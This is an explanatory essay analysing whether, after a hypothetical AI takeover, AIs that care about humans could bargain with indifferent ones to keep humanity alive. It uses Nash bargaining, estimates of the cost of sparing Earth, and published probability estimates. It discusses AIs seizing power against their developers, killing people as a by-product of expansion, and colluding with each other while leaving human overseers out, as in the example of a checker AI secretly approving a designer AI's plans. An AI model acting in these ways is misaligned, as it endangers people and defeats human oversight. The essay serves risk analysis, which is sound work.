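# Would a population of AIs bargain for human survival if only some of them cared about humans?

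## The question and the bargaining ideas behind it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and gain effectively all power. A takeover could leave power with many AI systems that want different things, though much of the writing on the subject imagines a single system whose goal determines what happens to humans. If most of the systems placed no value on humans and a few did, the few might be able to persuade the rest to leave humans alive by offering them something in return. Whether this could work depends partly on what AI systems would come to want and partly on how they would bargain. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide what they can gain by agreeing.

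In the simplest version, ten AIs together hold all power, and each controls a tenth of the resources. Humans can no longer stop any of them. Nine are indifferent AIs, which place no value, positive or negative, on what happens to humans. They would not set out to kill anyone, but they have uses for the land and energy that humans live on, and people would die as a by-product. The tenth is a caring AI, meaning one that would give up some resources so that humans survive. It need not be kind, and it may devote nearly all its resources to a goal no human would recognise. Can it get the other nine to leave humans alive, and how much would it have to give up?

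Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers nearly this case. They write that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, humanity might get a tenth of the universe by building many different AIs and hoping the good ones would strike a deal on its behalf. But they don't think people know how to do this. Developers grow AIs through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to hitting a target as narrow as caring about people in just the right way, even 10 percent of the time. They therefore see a thousand AIs with slightly different strange goals as no improvement on one.

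The objection is about whether developers would produce good AIs. It doesn't dispute the bargaining step, beyond qualifying it with a "perhaps". "Good" is a much more demanding standard than "caring". A good AI wants people to be free and to flourish, while a caring AI only has to be willing to give up something to keep humans from dying out. Developers who never produced a good AI might still produce caring ones, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that too. They argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that AIs will not care "in the way that matters".

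### Survival, the pre-AI baseline and a share of the future

People who argue about such deals often have different outcomes in mind. The least demanding is human survival, meaning that at least some humans now living, or their descendants, stay alive. This outcome could still involve enormous loss. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that, given a takeover, around 50% of living people die in expectation and literal extinction is around 25% likely. On those numbers, about a third of all people would die, on average, even in the takeovers that humanity survives.

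A higher bar is the pre-AI baseline, at which humans are as well off as they were before advanced AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a model of bargaining between humans and AI around this baseline. Humans get a share x of all resources, and the model calculates their payoff as 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) at a productivity of 1, for a payoff of about 0.63. To match that payoff later, they need a share of 1/s. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive for humans, one percent of the total would restore the old standard of living. Mohseni adds that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point.

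Another possible outcome is that humans get a large share of the future, such as the tenth of the universe in Yudkowsky and Soares's passage. Humans could live at the pre-AI baseline with only a tiny fraction of the reachable universe, and they could survive well below that baseline. So an argument that humans will lose nearly all of the future, even if it is right, doesn't settle whether they will die, and a deal that saves their lives may give them very little else. From here on, "bargain" means a bargain for survival unless another outcome is named.

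### Humans as the subject of the bargain

Humans after a takeover could be in a position similar to that of animals in a forest when a conservation charity pays the landowner to leave it standing. The animals have the most at stake but take no part in the negotiation. To be a party to a bargain, humans would need something to offer or withhold. Mohseni identifies two forms of such leverage. The AI may depend on what humans supply, or humans may be able to make it worse off if talks fail. An AI that does not care about humans leaves them above their pre-AI baseline only if these two forms of leverage together outweigh the share of resources humans need to be above it. In the ten-AI scenario, both are close to zero. If the AIs also have insatiable goals, which more resources always serve better, every unit left to humans is a loss to the nine AIs that do not care about them.

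Yudkowsky gives a further reason in *AGI Ruin* (last revised May 2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. A promise is useful to the other side only if they can tell whether it is sincere. Superintelligent AIs might be able to tell by examining one another's code, but humans cannot reason reliably about such code. He expects that in a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity, the superintelligences would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

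In his example, humans assign one AI to check another's designs. The checker secretly wants paperclips, and the designer secretly wants staples. The designer does not need to know what the checker wants. It can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, provided the checker can verify the commitment. The human overseers cannot verify it and cannot make a comparable promise.

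*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument: any given situation and goal has one best action, so better reasoners will think more alike, and superintelligences will predict each other more accurately than humans can predict any of them. This argument applies to near-ideal reasoners, but the AIs that exist at the time of a takeover could fall well short of that ideal and misjudge each other badly.

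Both arguments explain why humans would be excluded from the negotiations, but neither settles what the AIs would agree to do about humans. Exclusion would be fatal only if none of the AIs cared about humans. If one of the twenty superintelligences wants humans alive, the twenty can trade over human survival, and whatever makes promises between AIs reliable helps that AI as much as the others.

### How bargaining theory divides a gain

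Bargaining theory starts with each party's disagreement point, which is what that party gets if there is no deal. If some deal would leave every party better off than its disagreement point, there are gains from trade, and the parties have to divide them. One party may also offer another a side payment, which among AIs means resources that one AI gives another in return for its agreement.

The standard account of the division goes back to John Nash, who set out in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) what a reasonable agreement between two people should look like. No other available deal should be better for both. Removing options that they would not have chosen anyway should not change the agreement. If their positions are exactly symmetrical, they should gain equally. Nash proved that only one agreement meets all these conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains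 over their disagreement points, now called the Nash bargaining solution. The units do not affect the result. If one party measures its satisfaction on a scale ten times as large, every product grows tenfold and the same deal still has the largest product.

Nash assumed that both sides bargain equally well. A weighted version, which Mohseni uses and credits to the economist Ehud Kalai, drops that assumption and picks the deal that maximises

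(u1 − d1)^(1−p) × (u2 − d2)^p

Here u1 and u2 are what the deal is worth to each party, and d1 and d2 are their disagreement points. The exponent p, between 0 and 1, is party 2's bargaining power, meaning its advantage in dividing the gains, beyond what its disagreement point already gives it. Mohseni mentions that p might stand for patience, commitment or speed of action. At p = 1/2, the formula gives the same deal as Nash's plain product.

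Nash illustrated his solution with two people, Bill and Jack, who own a few small things and can swap them but have no money.

| Item | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

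In Nash's solution, Bill and Jack trade everything except the box and the hat. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and receives things worth 20, while Jack gives up 4 and receives 9. Their gains are 12 and 5, and *Nash bargaining example* gives the same figures. The product of the gains is 60. The ball goes to Jack even though Bill values it more. If Bill kept it, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, which is more in total but gives a product of only 56. Without money, handing over the ball is a slightly wasteful way to shift some of the gain to Jack.

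If the numbers in the table are sums of money, a side payment can remove the waste. Bill can keep his ball and swap just the book for the pen, the toy and the knife. That swap gains Bill 18 but gains Jack nothing, since he gives up items worth 4 to him and gets back a book worth 4, so he has no reason to accept it without a payment. If Bill also pays him 9, each gains 9, in line with Nash's result that bargainers who share a currency make the same money profit.

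The same 18 can illustrate the effects of disagreement points and bargaining power. If a neighbour has already offered Jack a trade worth 4 to him, his disagreement point rises from 0 to 4. That leaves 14 to divide equally, so Jack ends up with 11 and Bill with 7. If there is no neighbour but Jack has twice Bill's bargaining power (p = 2/3), Jack gets 12 and Bill gets 6.

In the ten-AI scenario, the caring AI is in Bill's position and the nine indifferent AIs, as a group, are in Jack's. The nine gain nothing from sparing humans and are probably slightly worse off for it, so they have no reason to agree unless they get something in return. This doesn't settle how much the formula predicts they would get in such a lopsided pairing, and two of Nash's simplifications fit the case badly.

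He considered only situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. The nine can affect the caring AI's well-being without its consent, because they can kill the humans it wants alive. Its disagreement point is therefore its own tenth of the resources in a world without people, which is worse for it than the tenth alone. When one side can deliberately worsen the other's disagreement point, threats become part of the bargaining.

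Nash also allowed the parties to agree on a lottery, and his proof relies on this. Humans either survive or don't, so a bargain in Nash's sense could in principle be an agreement to spare them with some probability. Side payments make this less likely, since the AIs can adjust the payment instead of the odds.

Formal work on conflict between humans and AI is of limited help with bargains of this kind. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models one AI facing humanity. It leaves the case of several AIs to future work, but conjectures that if even one of them stands to gain from confrontation, every equilibrium involves some conflict. Most of Mohseni's results also treat the AI population as a single party bargaining with humans.

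### What a deal for human survival needs

Five conditions must all hold for a caring AI to secure human survival through bargaining. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. This calculation only illustrates how the conditions combine. It is not an estimate of the odds, because the conditions are not independent: an AI that cares about humans will also try to keep them alive until it can bargain.

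1. **Someone cares.** At least one AI must prefer, at some cost to itself, that humans stay alive. If none does, nobody in the bargain has a reason to pay for them.

2. **That party holds resources.** An AI with no share of its own has nothing to pay with, however much it cares. In a larger population what counts is the holdings of all the caring AIs taken together, which form a caring minority when they have less than half of the AIs' resources. They must also be able to defend those holdings, or the others can simply take them.

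3. **The price is affordable.** The survival cost is the share of all resources that the AIs forgo by keeping humans alive. A caring AI's willingness to pay is the most it would give up for that purpose. If the survival cost were a thousandth of everything, an AI with a tenth of everything could cover it with one percent of its holdings, provided the others asked for no more than their losses. An AI that cared only enough to spend a hundredth of one percent could not.

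4. **The parties can enforce the deal.** Humans need protection for as long as they are to survive, while the indifferent AIs may want their payment at the start. Something has to stop them from taking the payment and later using the Earth anyway, and it has to go on working if some of them grow much stronger than the caring AI.

5. **Humans are still alive when the AIs strike the deal.** People could die in the takeover itself, or in the first rush to build industry, before the AIs have settled anything among themselves. A caring AI that gains its share of power only afterwards has nobody left to save, unless it or another AI has kept the means to bring humans back.

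## What keeping humans alive would cost

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, describes three ways in which an indifferent AI would end up killing everyone.

An AI could burn living matter for fuel. Soares recalls that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure in years. If he is right, all life on Earth holds roughly as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days, an amount the Sun puts out in less than a thousandth of a second. Soares argues that an AI will still take this relatively small amount, because it can use both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as the living matter yields more energy than it takes to collect.

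The AI could also freeze Earth by surrounding the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere) and taking the sunlight. And people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could rival the first. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied at length under Soares's post, considers a fourth route both more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere: rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate as a by-product. Waste heat alone could do it, since nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, which is negligible. They estimate the warming from larger amounts with a simple energy balance:

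ΔT / T0 = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1

Here ΔT is the warming, T0 is the present average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the fraction of it reflected back to space (0.3). Solving for Q gives the amount of industrial waste heat that would cause a given warming. A warming of 6 degrees, which might be enough to collapse global biodiversity, takes about 20 watts per square metre. That is about 500 times today's figure, or nine doublings of energy use. A tenth doubling would bring the warming to about 12 degrees, and heat stress could then make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. After twelve doublings the planet would be about 42 degrees warmer and could start to lose its water.

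At the 2 percent annual growth of the industrial era, ten doublings take about 350 years. The research organisation Forethought estimates that a self-replicating economy with free labour could double roughly every year, in which case ten doublings would take about a decade. The limit applies only to heat released on Earth, so AIs that wanted to spare the planet could move their industry into space before reaching it, and would lose mostly time.

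### Earth's share of the sunlight

The sunlight is the easiest part of the price to calculate. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is the planet's radius. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun to Earth. Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.4 million m / 300 billion m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that built a complete Dyson sphere and left a hole for Earth would give up that fraction of its solar income.

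A hole would not be enough, however, because the collectors turn sunlight into heat, and some of that heat reaches Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that a sphere of solar panels large enough to enclose Earth's orbit would warm the planet so much that life would need a planetary cooling system. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* gives the warming from a complete sphere as 140 degrees. Peters's alternative is a partial sphere at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun, which would capture 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees.

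On that design, keeping Earth's surface habitable means forgoing 96 percent of the Sun's output. This is an enormous loss within the solar system, but a tiny one if the AIs can reach other stars. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that anything leaving Earth now could ever affect between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The Sun matters more than a typical star because it is close, and AIs that left most of its energy unused might be slower to set out for the others. Even so, 4 percent of its output is several hundred billion times the power that humanity uses today.

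### What a delay costs

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are continually moving out of reach. Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that a signal sent now could still reach. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius is 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about three divided by 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The proportion is much the same for ships that travel well below the speed of light.

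A month's delay would therefore lose the AIs about one part in 60 billion of all resources. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AIs by closer to a month than a year, and that killing humans would gain them between a trillionth and a billionth of all resources. At Ord's rate, that gain is equivalent to avoiding a delay of between two days and five years. For comparison, Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. A billionth would be about $100,000.

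Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, reaches similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably slow the AIs down by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that this delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

Christiano and Greenblatt are both guessing at the length of the delay, and neither models how an AI economy would grow around a protected Earth. But their guesses could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion much. If sparing humans delayed the AIs by a century instead of a month, the AIs would lose one part in 50 million.

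The resources needed also depend on what the AIs preserve. Greenblatt distinguishes between preserving Earth, keeping people's bodies alive somewhere, and keeping only their minds as uploads (digital emulations of their brains). An AI with only a very weak desire to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in a shelter.

| What the AIs keep | What happens to the rest | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | Delay that would cost the same |
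|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, without catastrophic damage | Industry grows elsewhere | Probably under a billionth | Under five years |
| Human bodies, in a shelter | Industry may destroy the biosphere | Less than preserving Earth | No separate figure |
| Human minds, as uploads | Industry may use the whole planet | Perhaps a trillionth, possibly less | About two days |

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky (2024) calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone alive. That is about four millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth, although growing food and maintaining a habitat would take far more. Uploads would need even less energy, but not everyone would call them survival. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not be fine with it on reflection.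 A brain scan kept in storage without being run does not keep anyone alive, though someone could use it later.

Guarding against a rival AI would also take resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented under Soares's post, argues that several superintelligent AI police officers for each human would not use much energy compared with human bodies. Christiano agrees that the threat would be negligible for a very powerful AI, but he is less confident about weaker ones, which might struggle to be sure that humans were harmless without killing them. Guarding would therefore take the most resources just after a takeover, when the AIs have the fewest available.

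### A small price and no reason to pay it

Yudkowsky's essay argues that AIs would not spare humans merely because doing so would take very little of their resources. Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. He will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Similarly, an AI that leaves a hole in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth has slightly less energy for everything else it wants, and lighting Earth doesn't make up for that loss unless the AI wants something there to survive.

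Humans could not expect to earn the $77 either. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky argues that this result assumes both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that people can make more out of Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. If they can't, the superintelligence would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading for what people make with it. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but that work did not always cover the cost of their hay.

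The argument needs only one AI that wants all the sunlight, provided none of the others stops it. If every AI were content with a few gigawatts, they would leave plenty of sunlight for humans. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this, because a company whose AI settled for a small solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one.

Arnault was an awkward example because, as commenters on *The Sun is big* pointed out, he has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in question. But Yudkowsky had limited his claim to goals that Arnault has no interest in. He grants that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and says that almost everything depends on that condition.

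This leaves Yudkowsky and Christiano with little disagreement about how many resources it would take to keep humans alive. Soares likewise replied to Christiano that his own post was about what a completely indifferent AI would do, and that whether AIs would care slightly was a separate question. The sunlight argument refutes the claim that humans will survive just because keeping them alive takes few resources, but it doesn't show that they will die if someone wants to offer something in exchange for their survival. A third party who cared about the stranger could offer Arnault $78 to send the stranger $77, and Arnault would come out a dollar ahead without caring about the stranger.

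The same calculation works in the ten-AI scenario. If sparing humans delays all ten AIs by a month, each loses one part in 60 billion of its resources. If the caring AI compensates the other nine and bears its own loss, it gives up ten times that fraction, or one part in 6 billion of its resources. In general, the smallest fraction of its resources it can give up is the fraction of all resources lost by sparing humans, divided by its share of all resources. A caring AI with only a millionth of all resources would have to give up at least one part in 60,000 of its own.

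One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that an AI might care about humans a little, but not enough to keep them alive. If an AI would pay one dollar for a person's life, but the AI economy is rapidly taking Earth apart, then air, food and a place to live are expensive manufactured goods that a dollar won't buy. The tiny fractions above don't fully answer this objection, because they compare the cost of sparing humans with everything the AIs will eventually own. Most of that is in galaxies they won't reach for billions of years, while the cost falls in the first few years. A caring AI could therefore be rich in the long run but unable to pay at the time. It would have to promise the other AIs distant resources, and they would have to believe the promise.

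### Impatience and other goals that raise the price

The estimates also assume that the AIs are patient. An AI with a high discount rate values resources less the later it gets them, so it loses far more from a delay than the few galaxies that drift out of reach. Greenblatt warns that a very weak motive to keep humans alive might not be enough if a month's delay loses an AI much more than one part in a million by its own values. At a discount rate of 0.0012 percent a year, a month's delay already loses one part in a million, and human investors commonly use rates thousands of times higher.

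The table shows the effect in the ten-AI case, if all ten have the same discount rate and the nine ask only to be compensated for their losses.

| Annual discount rate | Loss to each AI from a month's delay | What the caring AI gives up, as a fraction of its holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 6 billion |
| 0.0012% | 1 part in a million | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
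| 10% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 100% | 5.6% | 56% |

Even at a discount rate of 1 percent, AIs would have to give up about 50 million times as much to keep humans alive as patient AIs would. That would still be worth it to a caring AI that had human survival among its main aims, but not to one with only a slight preference for it.

Other goals could have a similar effect. Christiano mentions AIs that specifically want to turn Earth into a giant data centre, and they might not accept any number of distant galaxies as a substitute. An AI racing against others could also lose much more from a short delay than the AIs would lose as a group.

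Impatience helps humans in some ways. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs have less to gain from a takeover, especially a slow one, and more reason to accept a deal from humans beforehand. Differences in patience would also help. A patient AI that cared about humans could give impatient ones its share of the energy and materials available in the next few years, which they value highly and it can do without, and keep its claim on the distant galaxies. It could then get them to accept a delay while giving up much less than the table suggests, if its early share was large enough to make up for what they would lose.

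## Whether some AIs would care about humans

Patient AIs would lose so little by keeping humans alive that even a very weak preference for doing so could be enough to make them do it. Christiano thinks AIs could easily have such a preference, while Soares and Yudkowsky doubt it. Much of their disagreement is about what exactly an AI would care about, and a bargain for human survival depends on that.

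### The case for slight care

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says that the way minds come to want things seems messy, and he suspects that most minds don't end up with simple, coherent preferences. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well. Many different sets of preferences could produce the same behaviour, and training doesn't remove a faint preference that never lowers the score.

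If an AI picks up stray preferences, some of them will probably concern humans, because it learns from text that people wrote and people judge much of what it does. Christiano adds that humans created the AI, interacted with it and at first seemed like important actors in the world. He sees many plausible ways for a mind to care a little about a civilisation like that.

Humans care a little about many things. Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist, or avoiding killing people they mostly don't care about. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI won't care about humans at all. He could see the chance that an AI would care slightly being as low as 50 percent, but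 not 10 percent.

Soares notes in his post that the horse population fell sharply after the car arrived, but horses did not die out, because some people like having them around. Most people have no particular interest in horses, so the care of a minority has been enough. Soares grants that an AI that enjoyed having humans around in this way would not kill them, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to make one.

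People's treatment of animals also shows the limits of slight care. People pay for wildlife reserves and animal shelters, but they spend far more on meat, and mild concern for chickens doesn't stop them from eating chicken. Slight care protects humans only if the AI has no stronger wish that conflicts with their survival. An AI that simply wants matter and energy can get nearly all of it elsewhere, but an AI with plans for humans in particular would need the humans themselves. Christiano's argument also allows for a conflicting wish, since messy training could leave an AI with a slight preference against humans as easily as one in their favour.

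### The case against

Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, which is getting an AI to want what its developers intend. But he is talking about care that lasts "in the limit of capability, under reflection".

The first condition matters because a more capable AI has more options. An AI that can only choose among a few replies to a user may serve people well whether it wants them to live or just wants them to sound pleased. Once it can build almost anything, those two preferences lead to very different worlds. The second condition matters because an AI may examine its own preferences, find that some conflict, and rewrite itself, and a weak preference left over from training might not survive that process.

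Soares cites two older ideas in support. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so becoming smarter does not make an AI kinder. The other is the fragility of value, which holds that an outcome can lose most of its worth if the goal behind it leaves out just one thing people care about. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so might repeat the same "best" day forever.

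The fragility of value is only weak evidence against survival, since there could still be living people in that repeated day. Orthogonality is more relevant, but it only implies that an intelligent AI could be indifferent to humans, not that AIs trained on human writing and judgements usually will be. Yudkowsky and Soares need claims about training to support that stronger conclusion. They guess that AIs won't pick up preferences from whatever concepts appear in their training text. They suspect that only humans do this, perhaps because of peer pressure and a tribal past. Even if an AI had a stray preference for "free people getting what they want", they mostly wouldn't expect it to survive once the AI began to modify itself. These are guesses, as Christiano's are, and nobody has observed a superintelligence reflecting on its preferences.

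Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against treating alignment as a scale on which an AI can score 95 percent. One AI might want what humans want but give this only a millionth of the weight in its decisions. Another might have drives resembling curiosity and conservationism. Both might look partly aligned in training. The first would have a reason to give humans something once it had plenty of resources. The second might spend its resources on a strange form of curiosity and keep a version of humanity altered to suit its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares think present training methods are much more likely to produce the second kind.

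### Caring about a substitute

In the discussion under his post, Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He expected this to end badly for actual humans, because the AI might build an "optimized" imitation of them instead, an outcome he counts as the AI killing everyone.

An AI might learn in training to want something that usually comes with living people, such as signs of approval. While it depends on real people for approval, it has reason to keep them well. Once it can make minds that approve of it, real people become an inefficient source, since they need farms and oceans and don't always approve. The AI still wants approval and may give up a lot to get it, but this doesn't keep people alive.

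One preference can also change how someone acts on another. Soares points out that people who want to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals. Yudkowsky and Soares mention insect larvae that eat their way through living flesh. If a humanity that could do anything let the larvae go on existing, it might at least give their victims an anaesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans could likewise want to change them to suit its other preferences.

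*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the book's online material, argues that the result would probably be horrible even if an AI valued humans as historical relics or found them, or something like them, the most fascinating things possible.

However, "horrible" and "dead" are different outcomes, and Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking whether humans would have a good future. Their list of ways an AI might care slightly about humans is a useful test. They offer the items as illustrations and don't expect any of them to happen. The last column below applies a much lower standard than theirs, which is whether humans survive at all.

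| What the AI cares about | What could follow | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Granting any human's wish | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | No |
| Granting wishes, with people kept apart for safety | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives | Yes, many in a terrible state |
| Upholding the values of the 2020s | The AI governs people by those values for tens of thousands of years | Yes |
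| Humans developing as it prefers | People gradually become something twisted to its will | Yes at first, later debatable |
| All life forms, nearly equally | It builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animal | Not necessarily |
| Human minds, at little expense in matter | It digitises everyone, and the first to master the simulation become permanent dictators | Only if uploads count |

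In at least half of these cases, some people survive for a long time or indefinitely. The list is therefore much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that slight care rarely leads to a wonderful future than for a claim that slight care rarely prevents extinction. The imitation that Soares describes is a greater threat to survival, because an AI that accepts a substitute for humans doesn't need real ones.

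A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AIs that learn from human culture might come to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally, and thinks this is likely by default. Such an AI would have no wish to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid trampling on the ones already here, even if it could replace them with replicas. This attitude would protect people well if the AI that had it also had all the power. It might not be enough if there are other AIs, because an AI that would never harm humans itself may still feel no duty to bargain with others to spare them. An AI cares in the sense that matters for a bargain only if it wants particular people to stay alive, whoever threatens them.

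### Greenblatt's probabilities

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives numerical estimates for these uncertainties. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the steps behind the estimates are more informative than the totals.

Greenblatt first considers deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, but he sees about a 20 percent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be impatient, for example, or caught in an industrial race, or they might never get round to it. He notes that people and organisations almost never do well at pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of what they do, though he thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might do better. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives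 0.68, so on his estimates there is roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough.

He then lowers the 20 percent to 15, because there is perhaps a 30 percent chance of a large motivation (more than one part in a thousand), which would probably overcome the obstacles. This raises the product to 0.72. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which raises it slightly more. This leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, and he thinks it would kill everyone in about three-fifths of those cases.

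Two other causes of death go into the total.

| Cause | Deaths on a large scale | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% likely | 15% likely |
| AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing | 8% likely | 4% likely |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% likely |

If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 percent. Greenblatt rounds the remaining 22 percent up to a 25 percent chance of extinction, which he defines as the takeover causing every human to be dead within 300 years. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

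The 85 percent covers both AIs that care about humans and AIs that don't care but expect someone else, such as aliens they meet later, to reward them for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt gives no separate figure for care that comes from the AI's own preferences.

He also doubts that training would leave AIs with an active wish to kill people, partly because an AI that reflected would probably settle on something less specific than a preference about the humans who happen to be alive. But the same reasoning counts against a lasting wish to keep those humans alive.

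A reader who replied to Greenblatt on the same page shared many of his intuitions but could not put the chance that AIs would care "even 'a little bit'" above 10 to 15 percent. Unlike Greenblatt, this reader divided the total by cause, giving about 1 percent to care from training, another 1 percent to trade with humans in other branches of the quantum multiverse who solved alignment, and 5 to 10 percent to dealings with aliens. If 15 percent replaces 85 in Greenblatt's first multiplication, the chance that a small motivation exists and is enough drops from 68 percent to 12. This number therefore accounts for most of the difference between an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of human survival.

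The reader gives the example of an AI that cares slightly about humans. It counts each human it kills as a loss of 1, and it values a star in human hands at 10 and a star in its own hands at 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad to it as losing eight million of its own stars. The reader concludes that the AI would slow its expansion to spare people but would give them nothing beyond what they need.

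The result changes with Ord's figures. Even if only 10²¹ stars, the low end of his range, are within reach, the AI would lose eight million of them by waiting about 20 minutes. If sparing humans meant a month's delay, it would kill them, even though it cared about them. It would have to care at least 2,000 times as much about each life to accept the delay.

The reader gives only a 1 percent chance that training would make the AIs care about humans, because this would require developers to get so much right that a takeover probably wouldn't happen. A takeover would therefore be evidence that the AIs involved don't care. Suppose half of all AIs care about humans, and nine in ten of those care so much that they would never join a takeover. Out of every 100 AIs, 50 indifferent ones and 5 caring ones would be willing to join, so only one in eleven of the willing AIs would care about humans.

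The strength of this argument depends on why an AI would care slightly about humans. A takeover is strong evidence against slight care if such care comes from almost achieving full alignment, as the reader assumes. It is much weaker evidence if slight care is a by-product of messy training, as Christiano suggests, because an AI could then easily care slightly about humans and still take their power away. The argument is also weaker when there are many AIs, because they don't all have to start the takeover. An AI that cared too much to join could still hold resources afterwards, unless the others had disarmed it.

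### Many AIs, but perhaps few independent chances

Having more AIs can raise the probability that at least one cares about humans. If each AI independently has a 1 percent chance of caring, the probability that at least one of n AIs does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 percent for 100 AIs. But if the 100 AIs are copies of five models, and copies of a model share its values, there are only five independent chances, and the probability is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent.

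Even the five may not be independent, because developers use similar methods. Perhaps those methods cannot produce care at all. The table shows how much a shared cause matters. In every row, an AI picked at random has a 1 percent chance of caring.

| What determines whether an AI cares | At least one of 5 models cares | At least one of 100 models cares |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, separately for each model | 5% | 63% |
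| A 50% chance that current methods never produce care, and otherwise luck, at 2% for each model | 5% | 43% |
| One cause shared by all models | 1% | 1% |

In the material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on many AIs. Their argument belongs near the bottom of the table, because more attempts don't help if they all fail for the same reason. Someone who thinks AIs come to care about humans by accident, as Christiano's picture of messy preferences suggests, would expect a result closer to the top row. Even then, the number of separate training runs would matter much more than the number of copies in use.

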